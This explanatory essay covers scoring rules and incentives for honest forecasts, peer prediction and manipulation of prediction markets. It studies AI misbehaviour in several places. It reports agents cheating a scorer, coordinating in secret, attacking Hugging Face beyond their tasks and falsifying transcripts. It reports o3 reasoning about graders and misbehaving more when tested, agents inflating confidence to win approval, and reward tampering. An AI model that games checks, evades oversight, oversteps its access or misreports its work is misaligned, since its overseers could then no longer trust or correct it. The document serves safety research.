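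Agreement training sometimes works. Rahman and colleagues found that models with extensive pretraining in mathematics and science improved even when their rewards were based on their own answers, while models without it did not. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains how training can help even when many votes are wrong. Updates from different questions change the same model, so errors that push it in inconsistent directions can largely cancel out.

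### Copies of one model

An equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but copies of one model share their weights, so training changes them all together. Suppose ten reviewers are paid for plain agreement, and each is honest 80% of the time and says "good" otherwise. If they train separately and one reviewer's honesty falls to 70%, the others stay above the 74% threshold, above which honesty earns more, so training makes her more honest again. If all ten are copies of one model, the same change takes the whole group below the threshold, and training then moves them all towards always saying "good".

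Copies also share their beliefs, even when a program samples their answers independently. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote among 64 samples is then right only about 3% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it examined.

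Running copies in separate environments also does not guarantee that they act independently. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board, and that agents coordinated to trick the program scoring them.

### Lies that training never samples

A peer-prediction score can discourage a lie only if the model tells that lie during training. If a model lies once in 10,000 answers and training samples eight answers per question, a lie comes up on about one question in 1,250. If the model lies only in situations that training never includes, the score has no effect on them. Replicator dynamics share this limit because a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, however high its payoff would be.

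The same problem affects correct answers, because once the right answer stops appearing in a model's samples, no reward can bring it back directly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, a method that checks whether correct answers are disappearing and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched.

Learners sometimes stay honest because they explore few strategies. The alternating ratings would pay Ann and Ben more than five times as much as honest ones, but learners that choose only among the four fixed strategies never discover this scheme. A language model that remembers earlier rounds has more strategies available and could find it.

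### Honesty after the scoring stops

Developers usually stop updating a model when training ends. A habit of honesty built during training, as Turner's account allows, can continue without any reward. But a model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty may behave differently when it thinks nobody is scoring it. In the promise test, the late version of o3 behaved more like a model that expects a grader, though it had not yet had safety training.

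In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed o3 through to release, looking for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. This reasoning became more common during reinforcement learning, and later training didn't reliably remove it. On an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% of responses to 58.3%. In a test where high scores would supposedly block the model's release, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

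The test about falsifying reports went much better, with misbehavior falling from 95.2% to 0.7% and reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments that directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed that awareness and decreased when they added it.

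## Forecasts that influence decisions and outcomes

An adviser's forecast often determines what happens next. Suppose a company asks a consultant how likely each of two projects is to succeed, funds the one she rates higher, and pays her the Brier reward for her forecast about that project. The company can't score her forecast about the other project, because nobody will find out whether it would have succeeded.

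The consultant believes that the first project has a 0.5 chance of success and the second 0.1. If she reports both numbers honestly, the company funds the first project and she expects a reward of −0.25. If she reports 0.05 for the first project and 0.1 for the second, the company funds the second and she expects −0.09. She therefore expects a higher reward from understating the better project's chance of success. The company can check only her forecast for the project it funds, which is honest, so her false forecast is never scored.

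An honest forecaster's expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is close to 0 or 1. Unlike a weather forecaster, the consultant can choose between two values of p. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this conflict in 2010, and Hudson (2024) explains their main result in *Joint Scoring Rules*. When a principal consults one adviser and always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule (one that ignores which outcome the principal prefers) can guarantee honest advice.

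The company can make the rule asymmetric by adding 1 to the consultant's reward when the funded project succeeds. She then expects p − p(1 − p) = p², as under RLCR. That is 0.25 for the first project and 0.01 for the second, so she wants the company to fund the first. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a general version. The principal pays the adviser according to its own satisfaction with the result, plus a proper score too small to outweigh the difference between any two options. This requires the principal to put a number on its satisfaction, which is easier for profits than for most other goals. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the principal wants or how honestly it can report its satisfaction.

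### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, found another repair, in which the principal gives every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company funds the higher-rated project with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. It then divides the consultant's reward by the probability of the choice it made. Her expected reward is

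0.9 × (score for the favored project / 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for the other project / 0.1)

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two expected scores. With honest reports, this sum is −0.34, whichever project the company favors. Reporting 0.05 for the first project lowers it to about −0.54.

To keep the consultant honest, the company funds the worse project one time in ten, which lowers the average chance of success from 0.5 to 0.46. Chen and colleagues proved that the company can't avoid such a loss entirely, because a strict incentive to be honest about every option requires every option to have a nonzero probability of being chosen. The probability can be tiny, but then the payments become extreme. If the company funds the lower-rated project only one time in a thousand, the consultant loses 810 when that project unexpectedly succeeds. Hudson points out that people often can't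 commit to taking a terrible option at random, and that training an AI system this way would require enormous amounts of data when the probabilities are very small.

If the company only needs to know which project to fund, it can ask for a recommendation and pay the consultant a share of the profits. She then recommends the first project, and the company doesn't have to randomize. But it doesn't learn whether the project's chance of success is 0.5 or 0.95.

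### Decision markets

Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations use markets to make decisions. In a prediction market run with a scoring rule, traders take turns changing a public forecast, and each earns the score of her new forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. A decision market consists of one of these markets for each option. Under Hanson's proposal, the organizer voids the markets for the options it doesn't choose.

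Chen and colleagues show how a trader can exploit this. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the market forecasts a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and voids the solar market, so she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction.

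The consultant steered her client towards the more predictable project, while this trader steers the company towards the option whose forecast she can improve most. Choosing at random and adjusting the payments removes both incentives. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) designed a version in which people trade securities instead of submitting forecasts, with the same expected payoffs.

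### Forecasts that change the event

The consultant's forecasts affected which project the company funded, but not how likely either project was to succeed. Other forecasts, which researchers call performative, affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a newspaper that predicts a bank run may lead readers to withdraw their money.

Suppose that when a forecaster reports r, the probability of the event becomes 0.2 + 0.6r. The only accurate report is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The table splits the forecaster's expected loss under the Brier rule into the penalty for inaccuracy and the remaining uncertainty about the event.

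| Report | Resulting probability | Inaccuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.006 | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.026 | 0.192 | 0.218 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 − 0.2(r − 0.5)², which is highest when she makes the accurate report, r = 0.5. She minimizes it by reporting that the event is either certain or impossible, both of which give an expected loss of 0.2.

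Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's belief once she has made it. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with only one fixed point in which a different report scores higher. In a broad class of randomly generated situations, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at the edge of the range. As with the forecaster who sold umbrellas, a small departure from accuracy lowers her expected score very little, and here she can usually gain more than that by shifting the event's probability.

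A situation can also have several fixed points. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of a bank run has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The forecaster could honestly report any of these, but depositors would much prefer 10%. The Brier rule gives 10% and 90% the same expected reward. But under the example's formula, the forecaster maximizes expected reward by reporting that a run is certain, which raises its probability to 94.6%.

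### How much a scoring rule can help

If the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, a short calculation with the convex curve G gives its error:

report − resulting probability = influence × G′ / G″

Influence is how much the event's probability rises per unit increase in the report. G′ and G″ are the slope and curvature of G at the report. For the Brier rule, the error is the influence times the distance between the report and 0.5.

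In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studied forecasts that move an event's probability part of the way towards the forecast. If an event would have a 70% chance without a forecast, and the forecast moves the probability a fifth of the way, the forecaster does best to report about 77%, which raises the true probability to about 71%. For events that start below 50%, she does best to understate the chance. In Chan's other model, an extreme forecast makes the event less certain, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems sure to win. Forecasters then do better to report probabilities closer to 50%.

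Chan suggests paying a fixed amount and running audits that are more likely to penalize a forecast the further it is from the original probability. This makes honesty optimal, but an auditor who can measure that distance must already know something about the right answer. Chan also notes that it isn't clear how to penalize an algorithm for failing an audit.

Based on the formula, we can instead fix the scoring rule by choosing a curve G whose slope is small compared with its curvature. If G is the exponential e^(60r), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/60 everywhere. In the example from the table, the best report becomes 0.525 and the resulting probability 0.515. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no event, a principal who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can use this method to make the error as small as they like.

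However, the incentives become very uneven. With this exponential, the penalty for a small misreport is about 22,000 times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2. A company can't sensibly pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and cents in another, and a model trained this way might learn very little about probabilities near 1/2. Every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

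With three or more outcomes, if the principal knows only a limit on the forecaster's influence, every proper scoring rule, even an extreme one, allows at least a certain amount of error. For small influences, that amount is at least proportional to the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes under the Brier rule, with the probabilities depending linearly on the report. The average straight-line distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These were toy situations, so we can't infer much from this figure about how far off a real economic forecast would be.

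### Why ordinary training may avoid the problem

All these results assume that the forecaster accounts for her own influence. Suppose a developer instead trains a model to match past outcomes, publishes its forecasts, and retrains it on what follows. If the model in the first example starts by reporting 1, the event happens 80% of the time, so the retrained model reports 0.8. The event then happens 68% of the time, so the next model reports 0.68, and the reports continue to approach 0.5, the fixed point.

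In the bank-run example, the same process leads to 90% if the first forecast is above 60%, and to 10% if it is below. The model isn't rewarded in either case for making a run more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also come close to a fixed point when each trader has little influence on the price.

This protection holds only if the developer never selects forecasts by the scores they bring about. Hudson lists several ways it can fail. A model may search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. A developer may train many models and keep the best scorers, which would favor a model that reports 1 over a model that reports 0.5. A model trained only on historical data may also behave differently once it detects that it can influence the outcome.

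### Forecasts with conditions attached

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which a government introduces social distancing if the forecast probability of a wave of Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without distancing the wave always comes. The actual probability is therefore 0% after any forecast above 50% and 100% after any other forecast, so no forecast can match it.

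A conditional forecast can solve this. The forecaster can say there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and both statements are true whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues proved that if the principal knows only which factors affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. Hidden factors that affect both the condition and the outcome can also remove this guarantee.

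It is easy to overlook a way for a forecast to influence its own outcome. Hudson describes a professor who asks how good lunch would be at each of several restaurants. Even with a separate forecast for each restaurant, a forecast of a disappointing meal could come true because it leads the professor to order something cheap. To prevent this, the forecasts would have to cover individual dishes as well.

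Even if the conditions cover every option, the principal will observe the outcome under only one of them, so the consultant's problem arises again. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can predict a terrible jam there, send everyone to Route B, and earn a good score for an easy forecast about Route B.

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the advantage of easy forecasts by subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable uncertainty from the penalty. The estimate requires at least two observations under each condition that occurs. Suppose the company tries the funded project in two similar towns, and the consultant forecast a 0.5 chance of success. If the project succeeds in one town and fails in the other, her penalty is −0.25, which is a gain. If the results match, her penalty is +0.25. When the true chance is 0.5, each case happens half the time, so her average penalty is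 zero. For the second project, an honest forecast of 0.1 also has an average penalty of zero.

The consultant then neither gains nor loses by understating the first project's prospects, so a small bribe from the second project's manager would be enough to change her advice.

### Advisers who compete

Hudson's solution is to consult two advisers and pay each the difference between their scores. Suppose Ida and Omar both know that the projects have chances of 0.5 and 0.1, and the company relies on the higher of their two forecasts for each project. If both are honest, each expects a payment of zero. Ida also expects zero if the company funds the project that is easier to forecast, because Omar's score improves as much as hers.

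If Ida understates the first project's chance as 0.05, the company still funds it because of Omar's forecast, and she expects to lose 0.45², or about 0.20, to him. If she reports a 0.9 chance for the second project, the company funds it and she expects to lose 0.64. If both advisers understate the first project's chance, either can gain 0.20 by reporting it truthfully. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, the company picks the best option and both advisers report honestly on that option. Among symmetric rules, only those where one adviser's gain is the other's loss can achieve this.

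The company doesn't have to take any option it considers unacceptable. If it randomizes only among acceptable options, the advisers have a strict incentive to be honest about each of those. It can also search a long list by repeatedly halving it, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. If one knows more, she may steer the decision towards the forecast where she has the greatest advantage, as the trader did in the solar market. Suppose the company averages the forecasts, and both advisers say that wind has a 0.4 chance. Omar thinks solar's chance is 0.7, but Ida knows it is 0.05. If she is honest, the average for solar is 0.375, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing. If she says 0.15, the average is 0.425, the company picks solar, and she expects to win about 0.41 from Omar. Two advisers could also coordinate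 to understate the chance of the same project without any combined loss. Copies of one model could do this easily.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. He designed the training to account for how each forecast would affect a simulated user's choice. Networks trained on their own scores became more accurate about the actions they steered the user towards, but their overall accuracy fell sharply after an initial gain, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. Networks trained against a copy of themselves kept improving on both measures. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. When the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same network, manipulation fell faster than when Hudson simply stopped rewarding it. This suggests that small disagreements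 do little harm, but Hudson didn't test an adviser with much better information than its rival.

### One prize for the best forecaster

Organizers of forecasting contests often give a single prize to the entrant with the best score. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If they all report 0.7, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning the prize. If one reports 0.75, she has the best score whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 70%, while her expected Brier reward falls by only 0.0025. A developer who keeps only the top model in a forecasting test is also running such a contest. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, encourages exaggeration for a similar reason.

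The organizer can restore honesty with a lottery. It first adds 1 to every Brier reward, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Each of the ten forecasters then has a chance of winning the prize equal to 10% plus a tenth of the difference between her score and the average of the other nine. The chances always add up to 100%, and each forecaster maximizes her own by reporting her belief. The incentive is very weak, though. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.8 lowers her chance of winning only from 10% to 9.9%.

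*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski 2021) presents two contests that give forecasters an incentive to report honestly. The first gives the most accurate forecaster a higher chance of winning than anyone else. For one event and two forecasters, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honesty picks the more accurate forecaster more often. With enough events, the second contest almost always picks the best forecaster. It requires that learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Questions about the same election or war would usually violate this requirement.

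### Confidence that earns autonomy

An AI agent that needs permission to act has a stake in its forecasts beyond their accuracy. For example, a coding agent might have to estimate how likely a code change is to work before a person or another program decides whether to approve it. If the agent earns a reward for completing tasks and needs approval to complete them, it gains by sounding confident.

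Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyze this conflict. An agent believes that its action will succeed with probability p, and it reports r. It receives a Brier reward with weight w_C, plus a reward with weight w_A if it gets approval. In the simplest case, the chance of approval is r itself and the task is worth 1 to the agent. Leaving out the part of the Brier reward that doesn't depend on the report, its expected reward is

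−w_C(r − p)² + w_A·r

The slope in r is −2w_C(r − p) + w_A, which is zero at r = p + w_A/(2w_C). With w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.2, an agent that believes 0.7 reports 0.8, as the umbrella seller did. Under the log score, for small w_A, the agent inflates its report by roughly w_A·p(1 − p)/w_C, so it inflates less when p is near 0 or 1.

Under this linear rule, the agent inflates every report by the same amount, except near 1, so a principal who knew the weights could correct for it. But the principal also approves many actions that will probably fail. A principal who wants to approve only actions with at least a 0.8 chance of success would prefer a sharp threshold. An agent whose estimate is just below the threshold then inflates its report to reach it, as long as its gain from approval, w_A times the value of the task, is greater than w_C times the squared distance between its estimate and the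 threshold.

Suppose w_C = 1 and the gain is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.8, every agent whose belief is at least 0.7 gets approval. If the principal raises the threshold to 0.9, agents with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 report 0.9 and get approval, while those with beliefs below 0.8 report honestly and are not approved. The principal then approves the right actions, although a report of 0.9 no longer means that the agent's belief is 0.9. This works only if the principal knows the agent's gain and the gain is the same for every task. If the gain is above 0.04, the principal will approve some actions with beliefs below 0.8 even with a threshold of 1.

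Inflated reports take many outcomes to detect. If an agent reports an 80% chance of success but succeeds 70% of the time, the principal needs about 84 outcomes before the gap reaches twice its standard error, and four times as many if the agent reports 75% instead.

The trilemma in the title is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence honestly and act without asking for help, all at once. This is almost true by definition, because an honest agent whose best action is below the threshold won't get approval. For training, it matters more which of the three goals the reward leads the agent to give up.

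Lovén and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning can make even an honest model overconfident. Suppose a model believes 0.7 and its reports vary randomly and symmetrically around that number. Reports of 0.6 and 0.8 have the same expected Brier penalty, but 0.8 gets approval at least as often, and over the whole range higher reports get it more often. Training therefore raises the model's confidence on average, however small the weight on autonomy. The proof applies to the Brier score and certain symmetric distributions of reports, such as a bell curve. If reports must stay between 0 and 1, the distribution may be lopsided, and training can then leave an honest model's confidence unchanged or lower it.

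They also ran an experiment with 540 combinations of settings. Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming up to 32 times each, and a program selected the answer with the highest combined reward for calibration and autonomy. They measured confidence as the typical probability the model gave to each word or word fragment in its answer, because asking it directly nearly always produced a confidence of 100%.

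Without selection, the Brier score was about 0.55, where lower is better. Choosing among 32 answers by calibration alone improved it to 0.27, but adding the largest autonomy reward raised it to 0.39. On questions that the model answered correctly less than 70% of the time, about 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, just above the approval threshold of 0.7, compared with 19% without selection. Two other small models showed a similar pattern.

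This confirms that the combined reward favors inflated answers when a model produces them, but it is weak evidence about training. The program selected answers using the theory's formula, it had access to which answers were correct, and no model was trained. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that training by gradient descent could produce different results.

In one of two proposed remedies, the principal sets a rule in advance that the agent must hand over any task on which its chance of success is below the threshold. A person or a more capable system then does the task. The agent still has a reason to inflate its confidence, so the principal needs some way to verify that the agent follows the rule and to enforce it.

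The other remedy is to have a separate critic state the confidence, and to reward it for calibration but not for autonomy. Honest reports then earn the critic the highest reward, but it needs as much information as the agent has about the chance of success. Damani and colleagues' comparison gives some reason for optimism, since a separate confidence model was almost as well calibrated as RLCR on HotpotQA. That model's training did not depend on whether anyone acted on its estimates. If developers also rewarded a critic for the number of tasks the pair completed, it would have the same incentive to exaggerate as the agent.

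## Tampering with the outcome or the instrument

The consultant and the bank-run forecaster influenced events only through what they announced. An agent can also change an event by other means, or falsify the record of it, as when a forecaster pours water into the rain gauge.

No strictly proper scoring rule removes the incentive to tamper with the outcome. The curve G shows an honest agent's expected score at each belief. Under a strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, so it lies below the straight line joining its two ends. At least one end is therefore higher than the point for any uncertain belief, and an agent that fixes the outcome at that end expects a higher score than an honest agent that leaves it alone. Under the Brier score, a forecaster gains as much by making rain impossible as by making it certain, so she will choose whichever is easier and then honestly report 0 or 1.

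A flatter curve would reduce this gain, but it would also weaken the geologist's reason to buy a survey. She earns more when she is sure what the drill will find, whether she learned it from a survey or slipped ore into the sample.

If a trader in a prediction market holds N contracts that each pay $1, and she can raise the chance of payment by Δ, interfering raises her expected payout by N × Δ dollars. Interference is profitable if this gain exceeds its cost, including any punishment she expects. She can increase the gain by buying more contracts before she interferes.

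### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

On Polymarket, a website for betting on real-world events, traders could bet on the highest temperature in Paris each day. The site settled these bets with readings from the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6, 2026, and by 5°C on April 15 evening, setting the day's high both times. On the second evening, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time.

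One trader had bet that the high on April 15 would not be 18°C. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* reports a $119 stake and a $21,398 profit. The trader must have paid about half a cent per $1 contract, which implies a market probability of about 1 in 180.

There is good evidence that something happened to the instrument. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area recorded the jump. France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and told DL News that it had filed a complaint because of "physical findings" on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor data.

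The evidence about who did it is much weaker. The $119 bet was about 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account. That fits someone who knew what was coming, but people who buy contracts at half a cent occasionally win. The popular theory that someone used a hair dryer or a lighter comes from online forums. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a French weather association suspects a betting scam.

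The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4. In July, France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, wrote in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that weather sensors "may have been hacked", but it named no culprit. It also announced that it had ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling, which it could do without determining what had happened to the thermometer.

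Polymarket's contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets on the instrument's readings. Tampering with it could also have endangered people who hadn't bet, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for takeoffs and landings.

### Ten seconds before the close

A trader can also change the real outcome instead of the record. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. Until August 2026, Polymarket settled it on the price at a single moment. Someone holding the contract could therefore buy Bitcoin just before the period ended to try to lift the price to its starting level or above.

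The contract began trading on February 12, 2026, which created a natural experiment. Dai and colleagues measured the imbalance between buying and selling of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period. Relative to the rest of the period, this imbalance was about 50% larger after the launch than before Polymarket offered any such contracts.

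The extra trading was largest when it was most likely to affect the result. In about 6% of periods, the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, so either outcome was about equally likely. The late increase in trading was 3.9 times as large in these periods as in the others. About a quarter of the final price movement then reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the other periods. A price change caused by real news about Bitcoin should have lasted longer.

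In a typical five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 of the $1 contracts, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance alone. The smaller market could still move the larger one because the price of Bitcoin typically changed by less than 0.07% over the period, so a small push at the end could decide the result.

Dai and colleagues then flagged the tenth of periods with the most lopsided final trading, 1,613 periods. In these periods, when the market gave one side at least a 90% chance and the late trading went against it, that side lost 34% of the time. In other periods, such favorites lost 1% of the time. This shows that late trading could overturn a nearly settled bet, but not why people were trading, since large trades against the favorite would cause more upsets whatever their motive. The better evidence of manipulation is that the extra trading began with the contract, was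 concentrated in close periods and partly reversed.

The main innocent explanation is hedging. Market makers, who offer to trade contracts with anyone, might have sold many "up" contracts and then bought Bitcoin to limit their losses. Dai and colleagues reply that the value of a nearly settled contract hardly changes with the price of Bitcoin, so its seller has little to hedge. They add that market makers' exposure builds up throughout the period, while the Bitcoin trading comes in a burst at the end. In the close periods, where the burst was largest, only the second argument applies, because the value of a contract near 50 cents is very sensitive to the price of Bitcoin.

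### Who made the money

Dai and colleagues identified 821 likely manipulators among about 243,000 accounts. Together, the 821 accounts made $8.2 million before fees in the flagged periods and roughly broke even in the other periods. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the flagged periods, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

Dai and colleagues included an account among the 821 if it had traded in at least five flagged periods and made at least $2,000 in them, so some of the owners may simply have been lucky. Lucky traders would also be expected to break even elsewhere. Applying the same test to 1,613 randomly chosen periods would show how much of the $8.2 million luck could explain. Market makers went from earning $215 per period to losing $381, which suggests that the flagged periods were different.

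The manipulation also made the price of Bitcoin less informative. In Dai and colleagues' model, other traders can't tell whether a late purchase comes from someone with news or from someone holding contracts, so they learn less from it. But this also makes Bitcoin easier to trade, because dealers have less reason to fear that a customer knows more than they do.

### Changing how the contract settles

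In August 2026, Polymarket switched to settling the contract on the average price over 60 seconds. A push confined to the last ten seconds moves this average a sixth as much as it moves the final price. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the new rule. Their test for likely manipulators flagged 921 accounts in the first period, and they followed those accounts into the second.

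| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in final ten-second imbalance since before the contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
| Upsets when late trading went against a favorite with at least a 90% chance | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Upsets of such favorites in other periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of the 921 accounts in flagged periods | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

Traders selected for past profits would probably have earned less later even under the old rule, so the new rule probably doesn't explain all of the sharp fall in profits. Only 323 of the 921 were still trading, and publicity may have scared some away, since Bloomberg had reported the first version of the study in July. The fall in upsets is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which accounts had been profitable. Dai and colleagues also found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades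 over the full 60 seconds.

A longer contract also helps. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same kind of settlement price, but the late imbalance rose by only about 7% at its closing times. In Dai and colleagues' model, each order before the close moves the price one step up or down, and a push can change the outcome only if the price has ended up near its starting point. Suppose each order has a 60% chance of going in the direction of Bitcoin's true value. The price is then back at its starting point 48% of the time after two orders, 20% after ten, and 1% after a hundred.

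### Agents with impossible tasks

In July 2026, AI agents attacked an outside company while trying to find out how a program would score them. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents involved had often received tasks made impossible by mistakes in the test. An agent can't score on such a task by working honestly.

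About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through their unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt's summary, within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any of the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, so they began looking for ways around this check. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

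The investigators understood that OpenAI had never set up the check the agents feared. The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to get around that check, so the harm depended on what they believed about the scorer. A principal who estimates the danger from a test's real weaknesses could badly underestimate it.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score, as most theorems about honest reporting assume. Penalties to an agent's score may do little to deter it if it is willing to sacrifice that score for others.

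The agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Those transcripts were also among the investigators' main sources of evidence, so tampering meant to mislead a scorer could have misled the investigators too. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Better tasks would have weakened the motive to cheat, and so would partial credit for declining a task, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If success earns 1 point and declining earns 0.5, cheating on an impossible task raises an agent's score by only 0.5 instead of 1. The designers wouldn't need to know which tasks were impossible, but successful cheating would still score higher than declining.

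### Scoring rules that don't reward harm

In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009), Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo asked when a principal can pay for forecasts without giving anyone a reason to cause harm. In one of their examples, a company asks its employees whether a product will be released successfully. An employee who could sabotage the release might do so to make her forecast come true.

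Suppose she gives the release a 0.4 chance of success. Under the Brier score, she expects −0.24 if she reports honestly and leaves the product alone. If she sabotages it and reports 0, she gets 0. To prevent this, the company can pay her a bonus of 1 if the release succeeds, as it did with the consultant. She then expects 0.4² = 0.16 without sabotage and still gets 0 with it. A bonus of 0.5 would be too small, because she would expect −0.04 without sabotage, which is less than 0. In general, to remove the incentive for sabotage, the curve G must never fall as the chance of the outcome the principal wants rises.

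This protection can be expensive because each employee who might cause harm needs her own stake in success; one bonus for the whole group is not enough. Shi, Conitzer and Guo proved that, in the worst case, the cost relative to a mechanism without this protection grows in proportion to the number of agents. The principal also has to prefer one outcome. Polymarket has no reason to want a particular temperature in Paris, so it has no preferred outcome to tilt the payments toward.

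The bonus also makes falsifying the record more tempting. If the employee can make a failed release look successful, she gets 1 under the rule with the bonus, which is 0.84 more than she expects from reporting honestly. Under the plain Brier score, she would gain only 0.24. A principal should therefore use such a bonus only if it can measure success reliably.

### Tampering with a reward signal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, analyzes the same problem for AI agents that plan ahead to earn reward. Such an agent might alter the program that calculates its reward, called the reward function, or the information that program receives, as someone does by heating a thermometer.

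Designers can prevent the first kind of tampering by having the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose a robot earns points for collecting diamonds but could rewrite its program to reward rocks instead. Under the current function, rocks earn nothing, so the robot has no reason to make the change. But it may have a reason to stop its owner from correcting the function. Everitt and colleagues describe another agent that plans as if the function will never change, so it has no reason to tamper with the function or protect it.

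For the second kind, they propose basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world rather than on an instrument's reading. A forecaster rewarded this way wouldn't gain by pouring water into the rain gauge, because she would know it hadn't rained. This requires a way to read the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs have to be accurate.

Both solutions also assume that a developer can decide what an agent's plans aim at. Training a language model gives much less control. If the model tampers with the record during training and isn't caught, it becomes more likely to do so again. The developer would need to prevent the tampering or detect it before rewarding the model.

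### Cost, stake and independent instruments

A principal can make interference harder or riskier, reduce what an agent stands to gain from it, or combine several instruments so that altering one isn't enough. Averaging the Bitcoin price made manipulation harder, because a manipulator now has to push the price further or hold it for longer. Punishment makes it riskier, but only if the principal can find the culprit. ANJ noted that Polymarket didn't verify the identity of its French and European users.

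Dai and colleagues suggest capping the number of contracts each trader can hold, but if accounts are anonymous, a trader could get around the cap by opening more of them. They also suggest choosing the closing moment at random. If it could fall anywhere in the last minute, a ten-second push would cover it only one time in six, though a successful push would still have its full effect.

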